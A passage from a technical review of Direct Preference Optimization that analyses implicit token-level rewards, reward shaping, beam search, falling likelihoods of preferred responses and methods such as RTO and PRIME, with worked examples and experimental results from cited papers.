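The same comparisons do not determine the token rewards. Suppose each a earns ln 2 immediately if no b precedes it, and every other token earns nothing. The returns are again ln 4, ln 2, 0 and 0. After a, the soft value is now ln(1 + ½) = ln 1.5, and the odds of a against b are still two to one. At the start, a has a Q-value of ln 2 + ln ½ + ln 1.5 = ln 1.5, as before, so its probability is still 3/4.

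This reward differs from the original by potential-based shaping, with a potential of ln 2 for the prefix a and zero everywhere else. The implicit reward belongs to the same class once the constant for the prompt is set aside:

| | Reward only at the end | ln 2 for each leading a | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a as first token | 0 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| b as first token | 0 | 0 | −0.69 |
| a after a | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
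| b after a | 0.69 | 0 | −0.41 |
| Either token after b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft value after a | 1.10 | 0.41 | 0 |

Choosing b after a is good in one column, neutral in another and bad in the third. The example has six token rewards, two for each of three states, but preferences determine only the three independent differences between the four returns. The remaining three degrees of freedom are the potentials of the three states. Preferences between complete responses therefore determine the optimal advantage, measured relative to the reference policy as in the last column, but not the "true" reward of a token.

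This ambiguity doesn't affect the difference between prefixes a and b when each is scored by the sum of the rewards already received and the soft value of what remains. Prefix a scores ln 3 higher in every column. The log-ratios can therefore rank prefixes of responses to the same prompt by their prospects for the complete response, but they can't separate reward already earned from reward still to come.

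Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove a general version for endless, discounted decision processes. Comparisons of complete trajectories do not determine shaping or the rewards of transitions that the agent can never reach. Comparisons of arbitrary fragments, including single steps and empty fragments, would remove the ambiguity about shaping. In the example, people who judged fragments by their rewards would prefer a fragment containing only the first *a* to an empty fragment with probability 1/2 under the end-only reward, 2/3 under the reward for leading *a*'s and 3/5 under the implicit reward.

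These results depend on the noise in people's choices. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference in return between two responses can be calculated from how often people choose the worse one. If people always chose the better response, their choices would show only that aa ranks above ab and that ab ranks above the other two. The ranking would be the same if the reward for aa were ln 9, but the optimal probability of aa would then be 9/13 instead of 1/2.

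Fragment comparisons also help only if people judge a fragment by the reward inside it. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens if people judge by regret but a researcher fits a return-based model to their choices. The fitted "reward" is then approximately the optimal advantage. In the example, with the KL penalty included, such judges would prefer the lone a with probability 3/5 under all three rewards, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the token a earns ln 1.5. The error does little harm to the policy, because using the optimal advantage as the reward preserves the set of optimal policies, but it matters if someone takes ln 1.5 to be the token's actual reward.

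### The two views side by side

| | Bandit view | Token-level view |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The complete response | The next token |
| Soft value | One per prompt, β log Z(x) | One per unfinished text, equal to β log Z(s) if the reward comes only at the end |
| Rewards that preferences can't distinguish | Those that differ by a function of the prompt | Those that differ by potential-based shaping |
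| What a prefix reveals | No reward of its own, though marginalising gives its prospects | The advantage of each token so far, but not its true reward |
| DPO loss | Same | Same |
| Optimal policy | Same | Same |
| Gradient | Same | Same |

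## The first experiments on token credit, search and falling likelihoods (2024)

Rafailov and colleagues drew three conclusions from the token-level derivation. A DPO model should assign credit to single tokens, searching for text that is likely under the model should amount to searching for high-reward text, and preferred responses should become less likely during training. They tested all three on TL;DR, a dataset of 64,832 comparisons between short summaries of Reddit posts. They fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, on summaries for one epoch (one pass through the data), then trained it with DPO for another, normally with β at 0.1.

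### Errors planted in summaries

In one post, a job applicant had named a salary range of 38,000 to 45,000 dollars and was offered 38,000 for an entry-level position. Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of the post and changed the offer to "250k" and the job to a "management position". They then computed each token's reward, β log(π/π_ref), in both versions and coloured the tokens by value. The wrong tokens stood out, while the rest had similar values in both versions. The second error stood out even though it came after the first. They show two more examples, with a "busted knee" added to the summary of a runner's post and an "iPhone" to the summary of one about video cameras. In all three cases, the sum of the token rewards was higher for the correct summary.

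An optimal advantage would produce this pattern if the whole reward came at the end. The token "250k" lowers the value of the text, the words after it don't lower it further, and "management" lowers it again. Summing the bandit solution over continuations gives the same interpretation. The DPO gradient doesn't itself single out the wrong tokens, so the model presumably learned to do so because false numbers occur mostly in rejected summaries, while ordinary words occur in both chosen and rejected ones.

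The evidence is a few coloured examples that the researchers edited themselves. They give no aggregate measure, such as how often the lowest-scoring token is the planted error, and don't compare their method with another way of scoring tokens. They call the result qualitative and ask for a larger study, which others later did. They also note that DPO models classify reasoning answers well on the RewardBench benchmark, but one can't tell from a correct ranking of two complete answers which tokens produced it.

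Training on complete responses also leaves the scores of partial ones unconstrained. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, note that two responses can differ greatly in total implicit reward even when their first few dozen tokens have nearly equal scores. To see where real responses diverge in quality, they took 1,000 pairs from the preference dataset UltraFeedback, truncated the responses at various points, had language models complete them and scored the results with a separate reward model. The gap in scores between preferred and rejected responses appeared early, then grew at a slowing rate.

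Their remedy is to cut the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one before training. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a judge model compares answers with those of a strong baseline, this raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's length-corrected win rate from 12.9 to 24.7 per cent. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the corrected rate rose from 65.9 to 70.4 per cent, but the raw rate fell from 63.3 to 58.2. Cutting also makes both responses in a pair the same length, so these gains may come as much from less wordy answers as from better credit for early tokens.

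### Why likely text is rewarding text

Instead of sampling token by token, some decoding methods train a value network and search for a continuation with high reward. Rafailov and colleagues consider a search that looks ahead to the token a_K and maximises the rewards along the way, including the reference term, plus the soft value of the text it reaches:

Σ_t [ r(s_t, a_t) + β log π_ref(a_t | s_t) ] + V*(s_{K+1}), with t running from 0 to K

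The equation behind Theorem 1 gives each bracket in terms of the optimal policy:

r(s_t, a_t) + β log π_ref(a_t | s_t) = β log π*(a_t | s_t) + V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t+1})

When these are added up, the intermediate values cancel, and the last one, −V*(s_{K+1}), cancels the value at the end of the objective. What remains is

V*(s_0) + β Σ_t log π*(a_t | s_t)

V*(s_0) depends only on the prompt, so the best continuation is the most likely one under the optimal policy. (V*(s_0) has a minus sign in the 2024 paper, which doesn't affect the search.) A developer with an optimal policy therefore needs no separate value network for this search.

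The objective favours both high reward and text that is likely under the reference model. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers with rewards of 0 and 1, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. With β at 0.5, the optimal policy gives them probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. A search for the most likely answer under this policy therefore returns the one with reward 0, while a search for the highest log-ratio, log(π*/π_ref), returns the one with reward 1.

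For complete responses, the equivalence follows directly from the 2023 formula for the optimal policy. The formula for prefix probabilities in the worked example shows that it also holds for prefixes if the reward comes only at the end. The token-level derivation also covers rewards that arrive partway through a response.

Finding the most likely text is a separate difficulty. Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial texts, called beams, extends each one and retains the most likely results. With one beam, it can miss the most likely response even if every probability is correct. Suppose one first token leads to two responses with probability 0.3 each, and another leads to a single response with probability 0.4. The search picks the first token because its total probability is 0.6, and ends with a response of probability 0.3. With two beams, it would keep both tokens and find the response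 with probability 0.4.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) studies generation guided by values of this kind. It constructs a case in which a method designed to maximise reward, given exact values, obtains a lower reward than a method designed for sampling. It also shows that small errors in a learned value function can accumulate over a long response, unless the learned values are the exact values for some other reward. The identity from Yuan and colleagues implies that the prefix log-ratios of a DPO model meet this condition automatically, so the remaining risk is that the implicit reward is wrong.

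### Results with more beams

Rafailov and colleagues ran beam search on models trained with three values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries that people had preferred, in random order to avoid position bias. Five beams raised the win rate by "10-15%" over one beam, but the researchers don't specify whether this means percentage points or a relative gain. From a win rate of 50 per cent, a gain in percentage points would give 60 to 65 per cent, while a relative gain would give 55 to 57.5 per cent. With 256 posts, a single win rate near 50 per cent has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 6 points either way, so the unit matters when judging the result.

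With more than five beams, the summaries grew much longer and the win rate fell, even though GPT-4 tends to favour long answers. In one printed sample, the original post is about a security guard who pushed a man in a wheelchair to hospital. In the one-beam summary, the guard does so "because I had headphones in", which reverses the point of the story, while the five-beam summary gets it right. For a post about a woman who had pricked herself on a used syringe at work, the 20-beam output was an adequate summary followed by text copied from the original post.

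An appendix repeats the test with a 6-billion-parameter model that CarperAI, an open research group, had trained on TL;DR with PPO. Two beams raised the win rate and shortened the summaries, but five or seven lowered it and made them much longer. This shows that the effect isn't specific to DPO. The equivalence also applies to any policy that is optimal for the RLHF objective, whichever algorithm produced it. The comparison doesn't show whether DPO or PPO works better with search, because the PPO model was larger and came from a different training run.

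The rise in quality alone wouldn't confirm the theory, because using a few beams often improves the output of ordinary language models too. *If beam search is the answer, what was the question?* (2020) reviews work on the "beam search curse", in which wider beams make text worse, and notes that many researchers blame a bias towards short sentences. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) also found that generated text gets shorter on average as the number of beams rises. Rafailov and colleagues found that text got longer with more beams, so a bias towards short sentences doesn't explain their result.

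The difference may have a technical reason. Every added token multiplies the probability of a text by a number no greater than 1, so a longer text can score higher only if its extra tokens are nearly certain or an early end is very unlikely. Many beam-search programs divide the log-probability by length, which favours longer output. They then no longer maximise the quantity in the derivation. Rafailov and colleagues don't mention a length correction in their sampling settings.

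### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Their explanation is that a wide search exploits errors in the learned reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had measured this effect in RLHF in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one fixed reward model in place of human judges, trained a second on its labels and optimised against the second. Optimising too hard against the second model can lower the score from the first.

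DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found much the same overoptimisation. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR, using seven values of β and three losses: DPO, IPO (which aims for a fixed margin between the two responses) and SLiC (which stops widening the margin once it is large enough). As the KL divergence from the reference model increased, GPT-4's win rates first rose and then fell. Models with a loose KL constraint did best after only a quarter of an epoch. The smallest model deteriorated most readily, and IPO was less prone to overoptimisation than the other two losses.

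The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to RLHF, in which quality equals d(a − b log d), also described these win rates. Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b are constants. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the data don't show that this formula is the right one. Penalising length changed the trade-off between divergence and quality but didn't remove the decline. For DPO and SLiC, how accurately the implicit reward ranked recorded pairs had little or no relation to the quality of the model's own summaries.

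Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trace the problem to the fact that many policies can fit a finite dataset equally well, a weakness Hejna and colleagues had already found in CPL. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses that are equally likely under the reference model, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one for the second over the first. DPO's loss is lowest whenever the first two have equal probabilities, so it is the same for a policy with probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 as for one with 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98, which nearly always gives the response that nobody has judged. In a small artificial decision tree, training with any of the three losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

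This argument treats complete responses as actions, so it explains over-optimisation without a token-level account. It could also explain the decline under wide beam search, since a more thorough search is more likely to find responses whose implicit reward is too high. But the experiments varied training, not the number of beams, so they don't test that explanation directly.

Search can still help with more than five beams. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning* (2024) trains an explicit value function alongside the policy and uses it to choose between steps of a mathematical solution. Compared with greedy decoding, search with seven beams improved accuracy by a relative 11.4 per cent on the school-level benchmark GSM8K and 17.9 per cent on the harder MATH. These tasks differ too much from summarisation for the results to show which kind of value function is better.

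Rafailov and colleagues suggest another safeguard, based on V-STaR, in which one model proposes several chains of reasoning and a DPO model ranks them. They suspect the ranking is harder to exploit because the candidates come from a model that isn't optimising it.

### Guiding a large model with a small one

Some methods change a large model's output without training it. They take a small model before and after tuning and use the ratio of the two probabilities for each token to adjust the large model's distribution:

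π(a | s) ∝ π_base(a | s) ( π_proxy(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) )^α

Here π_base is the large model, π_proxy the small tuned model, π_ref its untuned version, and α the strength of the adjustment. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024) does this by adding the difference between the small models' logits to the large model's logits, which corresponds to α = 1. It used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and its untuned version to guide larger Llama 2 models. The combination outperformed the small chat model in every test except one on toxic text, where the difference was 0.1 per cent.

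Rafailov and colleagues interpret the ratio as an advantage. If the small model is optimal for a reward under a KL penalty of strength β, its log-ratio is the optimal advantage divided by β, and the adjustment factor is the exponential of α/β times that advantage. They use β for both α and β, which hides the division. Under this interpretation, proxy tuning resembles methods that train a critic to guide each token. The interpretation needs values for unfinished text, but proxy tuning came first and doesn't depend on it.

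The advantage is also specific to the small model, so the combination is inexact even when that model is perfect. In the two-token example, the ratios for the first token are 1.5 for a and 0.5 for b. Suppose a large model starts with either token equally often but almost always writes b after a. With proxy tuning at α = 1, the probability that the first token is a is 3/4, whereas multiplying the large model's probabilities for whole responses by the small models' ratios gives 2/3. The ratio for a is too high because it accounts for the possible response aa, which the large model hardly ever writes.

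The approximation can still be useful. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) combined the base model Llama 3.1 8B with two 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models, one tuned and one untuned. It worked with bytes instead of tokens, so the models didn't need a shared vocabulary. The combination consistently beat both the Llama model and the tuned OLMo model.

*Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same ratio to choose between longer pieces of text. The large model writes several continuations, each of a fixed number of tokens, and the search keeps those whose prefixes have the highest log-ratio under the two small models. This log-ratio, summed over the tokens so far, measures the change in soft value since the prompt, which makes it a better guide to the final total than a partial sum of rewards usually is. If each continuation is a complete response,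 the method reduces to picking the best of several answers, which requires only the bandit view. With shorter continuations, the search can use prefix scores to abandon a bad answer early.

On AlpacaEval 2, small models with win rates of about 10 per cent raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's win rate from 34.4 to 37.9 per cent and GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct's from 16.0 to 20.1 per cent. *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance* (2024) uses the same search and ranks prefixes by either the log-ratio or a separately trained value function.

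### Why preferred responses become less likely

DPO raises the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and one might expect the preferred response's own probability to rise. In practice both often fall, the rejected one faster. Rafailov and colleagues observed this on TL;DR and derived a reason from the average log-ratio under the reference policy:

Σ_a π_ref(a | s) β log( π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ) = −β KL( π_ref ‖ π )

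The equation follows from inverting the fraction inside the logarithm, which changes the sign. At the start of training the two policies are the same, so both sides are zero. Once they differ, the KL divergence is positive, so the average implicit reward must be negative.

The identity concerns an average over samples from the reference model, so some responses can still gain probability. In the multiplication example, the correct answer has an implicit reward of 0.095 and the wrong one −0.905. The reference model gives the correct answer 80 per cent of the time, so the average implicit reward is −0.105, even though the correct answer has become more likely.

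The conclusion about preferred responses also depends on how the reference model was trained. Developers commonly fine-tune the model on the preferred responses before DPO and use the result as the reference. If that fine-tuning works perfectly, the preferred responses have the same distribution as samples from the reference model, so their average log-ratio must fall too. In the experiment without this fine-tuning, implicit rewards showed little trend, and those of preferred responses stayed above zero. Despite its stable likelihoods, the resulting model wasn't good. It answered two of the three posts in the printed comparison in Chinese script.

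The argument also applies to whole responses. Replacing a with a complete response y, and s with the prompt x, gives the same identity, and Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues use that version in their study of over-optimisation. The bandit view therefore explains the decline in likelihoods as well as the token-level derivation does, although the abstract of the 2024 paper presents the decline as one of three insights from that derivation.

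The identity holds for fresh samples from the reference model, whereas training adjusts the policy to the particular responses in the dataset. If a model had a separate logit for every token in every state and the dataset had only one pair per prompt, a small DPO step would always raise the probability of the preferred response, because no other pair could interfere. The average on held-out responses could still be negative. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that preferred responses lost probability on both training and test data. Only the fall on test data fits the identity without further assumptions. The fall on training data must depend on how an update for one text affects others through shared parameters.

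### Similar responses and displaced probability

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the fall "likelihood displacement" and show that it can occur even when a model is trained on a single prompt with one preferred and one rejected token. At its lowest point, the probability of the preferred token had fallen by 0.21 to 0.96. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose. The fall also occurred in models without prior fine-tuning, so fine-tuning on preferred responses can't be its only cause. With one-token responses, the bandit and token-level views describe the same problem, so the explanation can't depend on a sequence of decisions.

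Their explanation starts from how a network computes logits. It represents the text so far as a vector, called a hidden embedding, and multiplies this by a vector for each token. A DPO step moves the hidden embedding along the difference between the vectors of the preferred and rejected tokens. If "No" and "Never" have similar vectors, the difference contains little of what they share, and an unrelated or opposite token may gain more than "No" does.

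For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score called CHES. It adds up the hidden embeddings along each response in a pair, takes the inner product of the two sums and subtracts the squared norm of the preferred response's sum. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs, with scores that differed between groups. On UltraFeedback, the likelihood of preferred responses fell more for groups with higher scores and rose for those with the lowest scores.

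Pal and colleagues had argued in 2024 that DPO lowers the likelihood of preferred responses when the two responses in a pair differ by only a few words. Razin and colleagues also tested this explanation and found that the number of edits between the two responses did not predict the fall in their data. Both groups attributed the fall to similarity between the responses, but in these experiments only similarity inside the network predicted it.

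Other researchers attribute the falling likelihoods to the loss itself. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) notes that driving the rejected response's probability towards zero can reduce the loss whatever happens to the preferred one. Because the loss uses logarithms, a given absolute change in probability also affects it more when the probability is small. According to *MaPPO* (2025), another analysis describes a "squeezing effect", in which pushing down rejected responses moves probability to the response that is already most likely under the model. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives a condition for one training step: a response gains probability if its true chance of winning is higher than the chance of winning the current model assigns to it.

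Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, explain the falling likelihoods of whole responses. They prove that the DPO loss can also be derived from a problem in which the penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. If a response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as every response in it, the best policy for this problem gives each response in the dataset at most 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of its reference probability. The penalty for a response in the dataset is lowest at that point, and the remaining probability can go to the outside response without any penalty. The proof doesn't establish that training reaches such a policy.

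Their experiment does show how persistent the fall can be. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR for four epochs, with the original model as the reference. Of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.63 per cent lost more in every later one. A modified loss that counteracts the fall more strongly as a response's probability drops reduced this share to 4.21 per cent.

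### Whether the fall does harm

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues compared win rates with the average implicit reward of preferred responses on held-out data. As that reward fell, win rates first rose and then declined. They concluded that some loss of likelihood is necessary for improvement. This is consistent with the identity, since a policy can't improve without moving away from the reference.

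The effect of a falling likelihood depends on where the probability goes. Razin and colleagues trained models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs in which both responses were often refusals. The refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5 to 54.8, because probability moved from preferred refusals to harmful answers. Training only on the 5 per cent of pairs whose responses were least similar, by a length-adjusted score, prevented this. Adding a term that rewards the preferred response's likelihood also prevented it, but raised refusal rates less. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO worsened performance in mathematics and reasoning. Few responses to such problems are correct, so displaced probability is likely to go to a wrong one.

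In the experiment by Pipano and colleagues, DPO's win rate against the reference model fell from 51.8 per cent after one epoch to 45.0 after two and 34.7 after four. With the modified loss, the win rate stayed between 50.6 and 51.0, which suggests that the change prevented the decline but did little to improve quality.

Xiao and colleagues point out, citing earlier experiments, that a higher likelihood for preferred responses doesn't guarantee better output either. The course of training also varies. In the vision-language models of *ACPO* (2026), the implicit reward of preferred responses rose, then declined after about 1,000 steps to roughly +2, while the reward of rejected responses fell to −25. At +2, the preferred responses were still more likely than under the reference model, so the KL identity can't explain the decline.

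Many developers now include a fine-tuning term on the preferred response in the loss. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that this largely suppressed the fall in likelihood in its experiments, but it reports no test of whether the fall would have occurred without the term.

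## Token rewards from DPO as a training signal (2024 to 2026)

A DPO model can also supply the rewards for training another policy. DPO learns from a fixed set of responses, which may become less similar to the policy's outputs as the policy changes. Reinforcement learning uses new responses from the policy but usually has only one score for each. Since 2024, several methods have given every token of a new response its own reward, β log(π/π_ref), computed with a model trained on judgements of whole responses.

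### Reinforced Token Optimization

In April 2024, the same month as Rafailov and colleagues, Zhong and colleagues independently derived the token-level form of DPO. Their algorithm, Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), trains a model π_dpo with DPO and then freezes it. A second policy π starts from the reference model and learns with PPO. It writes a response to each prompt, and every token earns

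r_t = β₁ log( π_dpo(y_t | s_t) / π_ref(y_t | s_t) ) − β₂ log( π(y_t | s_t) / π_ref(y_t | s_t) )

The first term is the token's implicit reward under the DPO model, and the second is the usual KL penalty. Zhong and colleagues also add a score from a small explicit reward model at the last token to prevent very long or very short responses.

Adding up these rewards gives a bandit problem with a familiar solution. Without the reward model's score, the optimal policy is

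π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) ( π_dpo(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )^(β₁/β₂)

If β₁ and β₂ were equal, PPO could at best reproduce the DPO model. Zhong and colleagues set them to 0.05 and 0.01, so the exponent β₁/β₂ is 5. If DPO doubled a response's probability, that response gains a factor of 32 before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. RTO thus moves the policy further in the direction that DPO had already moved it. Their PPO code also normalises rewards, which changes the effective ratio.

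They trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, which also uses a judge model. After corrections for length and style, RTO scored 27.0 and 20.3, compared with 19.5 and 16.2 for PPO and 17.4 and 13.2 for DPO. SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, scored 25.5 on AlpacaEval 2, close to RTO, but only 14.5 on Arena-Hard. On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred RTO's output to DPO's 61 per cent of the time and to PPO's 67 per cent. With 100 posts per comparison, the margin of error is almost 10 points, so the lead over DPO is barely significant.

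### Placement or total

RTO differs from DPO in several ways at once, since it adds fresh samples, a reward model and the computation of PPO. Zhong and colleagues moved the DPO rewards around to find out which part matters:

| Variant | Where the DPO reward arrives | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Nowhere | 19.5 | 16.2 |
| Delayed | All at the last token | 21.1 | 13.1 |
| Semi-RTO | At the end of each sentence | 23.8 | 19.0 |
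| RTO | At every token | 27.0 | 20.3 |
| RS-PPO | At every token, with the sum subtracted again at the last | 27.5 | 19.2 |

The delayed variant differs from RTO only in lacking dense rewards. It beats DPO by 3.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 but does not beat it on Arena-Hard, so fresh samples and extra computation explain little of RTO's advantage. Spreading the same total reward over the tokens adds 5.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.2 on Arena-Hard.

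RS-PPO changes the total instead of the placement. Because it takes the DPO rewards back at the end, only the explicit reward model's score remains in the total. This is potential-based shaping, with the running sum of log-ratios as the potential and a value of zero for the finished text. RS-PPO does about as well as RTO, which led Zhong and colleagues to conclude that the DPO rewards help mainly as shaping. (RS-PPO is harder to compare with plain PPO, which used a reward model with 8 billion parameters instead of 1 billion.)

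RTO and the delayed variant have the same optimal policy, so a perfect optimiser would score equally with both. PPO is imperfect, and one of its settings suggests why the placement of rewards matters. PPO computes a token's advantage by mixing later rewards with the critic's estimates, and Zhong and colleagues multiply the weight of later terms by 0.95 for each token. A reward 100 tokens ahead then has a direct weight of 0.6 per cent, and the rest has to come from the critic's estimates. Dense rewards make the policy less dependent on the critic.

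### What the sample-complexity argument assumes

Zhong and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to prefer token rewards. A learner submits a response of H tokens from a vocabulary of size A and receives its log-probability under a strong language model π*, either as one total or token by token. The learner must find the most probable response.

A learner that sees only the total reward for each response may have to try all A^H responses, where A is the vocabulary size and H is the response length. Token rewards let it rule out many responses at once. If the best response has a probability of at least A^(−ξ), it can't begin with a prefix whose probability is lower than that, so the learner can skip every response that does. The paper concludes that A^(ξ+1) responses are enough, or A^H if that is smaller. If the best response has 100 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each and the vocabulary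 size is 50,000, ξ is just under 1, and the formula gives about two billion responses instead of 50,000^100.

The proof slightly undercounts the tries the strategy can need. With a vocabulary of two tokens, ξ = 1 and a single likely path of five tokens, the formula allows four tries, but the strategy can need six, one for the path and one for each branch that leaves it. The bound needs an extra factor of up to H, which still leaves an exponential gap.

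A more serious limitation is that the proposition assumes the learner is given the token rewards. RTO has to learn them from comparisons of whole responses, and the proposition doesn't count the data this requires. The token rewards are also unusually informative, because log π* for a token already reflects everything that may follow it. If the same total reward arrived with the last token, a learner in a token-level MDP would again face A^H responses. The advantage therefore comes from the information in the rewards, not from describing the problem as an MDP.

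A second theorem does start from comparisons. It assumes that a token's reward is a linear function of known features and that the learner can compute the exact optimal policy for any reward. The learner also lowers its reward estimates where data are sparse. Under these conditions, the policy's shortfall typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of pairs, but the bound's constant grows exponentially with the largest possible return. The practical algorithm uses DPO and PPO in place of these steps, so the guarantee doesn't extend to it. In experiments, RTO matched PPO's result on AlpacaEval 2 with about an eighth of the data and kept improving as data were added, while PPO levelled off early.

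### Process rewards from right-or-wrong labels

Developers can often check the final answer in mathematics and programming, so they have labels for single responses instead of preferences between pairs. They would also like a process reward model, which scores the intermediate steps of a solution, but its training data usually takes a lot of resources to produce. Math-Shepherd, for example, samples several completions from every step and counts how many end correctly, so a ten-step solution with eight completions per step requires 80 samples.

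Yuan and colleagues avoid this by training an implicit reward on whole answers and using it to score each step. As the token-level derivation showed, if the entire reward comes with the last token, the running sum of an optimal model's implicit rewards is V*(s_t) − V*(s_0), the value of the text so far minus the value of the prompt.

DPO would need a right and a wrong answer to the same question. Yuan and colleagues also use a cross-entropy loss, which works on one answer at a time. With l = 1 for a right answer, l = 0 for a wrong one and r̂ for the summed log-ratios, it is

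L = −E[ l log σ(r̂) + (1 − l) log( 1 − σ(r̂) ) ]

If the answers come from the reference model, as they did in the main experiments, one can work out the ideal result. Pushing the implicit rewards of wrong answers down without limit reduces the loss and frees probability for right ones. The loss is lowest when all right answers to a question gain by the same factor. The ideal model is therefore the reference model restricted to its right answers. Let p(s) be the probability that the reference model completes the text s correctly. By Bayes' rule, the running sum is then

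β log( p(s) / p(x) )

where x is the prompt. A step that halves the chance of success lowers the sum by β log 2, or 0.035 with the β of 0.05 that Yuan and colleagues used. This holds whether the chance falls from 0.8 to 0.4 or from 0.02 to 0.01. Labels for whole answers can therefore determine step scores in principle, but only weakly when there are few answers per question.

Their training data had 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each, all generated by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. To test the scores, the researchers used three language models to generate 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each of 500 competition problems, and the reward model picked the solution whose worst step scored highest. Average accuracy was 50.4 per cent with DPO, 48.4 with cross-entropy and 47.8 with the researchers' own version of Math-Shepherd, which used about 39 times as much computation as the cross-entropy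 model. Without selection, the three language models averaged 39.1 per cent.

Training accounts for less than half of the improvement over that figure. When Yuan and colleagues ranked solutions by the log-probabilities of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with no reward training, the average was already 45.8. Extra training on step labels from Math-Shepherd didn't help, though they caution that those labels were noisy.

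The models were much worse at solving problems than at ranking solutions. The ideal cross-entropy model would solve every training problem that the reference model can solve at all. On the 500 test problems, the actual cross-entropy model scored 28.6 per cent and the DPO model 25.8, both well below the 45.2 of the model they started from. Only the model trained with a loss called KTO beat the starting model, with 46.6, and it was the worst at ranking. A model can therefore be a useful source of rewards and a poor policy, which is a practical reason to train the reward model and the policy separately.

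### PRIME

A fixed reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the responses it learned from. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, keep retraining it. Their method, PRIME, starts with three copies of one language model, which serve as policy, implicit reward model and reference. All token rewards are therefore zero at first. Each round then has four steps:

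1. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, normally four, and a program marks each one right or wrong. A filter drops some prompts according to how many answers were right.
2. The implicit reward model assigns each token its log-ratio reward.
3. The reward model takes a training step on the same answers and labels, using the cross-entropy loss.
4. The policy takes a training step with PPO's clipped loss, using both the labels and the token rewards.

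In its simplest form, the advantage of token t is the label plus all the token rewards from t onwards:

A_t = l + Σ_{i≥t} r̂_i

The default version uses RLOO, which also subtracts the average score of the other answers to the same prompt.

Cui and colleagues ran four reinforcement learning algorithms with and without PRIME on a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B. After 240 steps, the average scores on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks were:

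| Algorithm | Labels only | With PRIME |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 36.9 | 41.0 |
| REINFORCE | 36.0 | 37.8 |
| GRPO | 36.1 | 37.8 |
| PPO | 35.8 | 39.4 |

These gains of 1.7 to 4.1 points are a better measure of PRIME's contribution than the paper's headline figure of 15.1, which compares the final model with the one before reinforcement learning and so includes any gain from training with the labels alone.

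Both columns use fresh answers from the current policy, so sampling can't explain the difference. Extra computation can't explain much of it either. A PRIME step took 680 seconds, 28 per cent more than RLOO's 531 (the paper says 24 per cent), but PRIME reached RLOO's final training reward in 40 per cent of the steps, or about half the time. PRIME also kept its lead in runs of 800 steps and in runs with 16 answers per prompt.

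The reward model benefited from fresh data. Cui and colleagues trained one in advance on 500,000 additional examples. When they froze it, it became steadily worse at telling the policy's right answers from its wrong ones, whereas versions that kept learning got better. Starting from the policy's own initial model worked better still, even though that model had no reward training. It made almost no difference whether the reward model learned from labels with cross-entropy or from pairs with DPO, with average scores of 32.3 and 32.4 respectively after 96 steps.

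### How much of PRIME's gain is token credit

Cui and colleagues didn't test a version with all of the implicit reward at the last token, which is the comparison that isolated dense rewards in RTO. A little algebra helps to fill the gap. Let v(s_t) be the running sum of token rewards before token t, and r̂(y) the sum over the whole answer. The rewards from t onwards are the whole sum minus the part already received, so

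A_t = l + r̂(y) − v(s_t)

The last term depends only on the text before the token. Subtracting such a term from a policy gradient reduces noise but doesn't change the average update. Apart from clipping and the details of normalisation, PRIME in this form therefore has the same average update as a bandit method with reward l + r̂(y), and the token-level information affects only how noisy the updates are.

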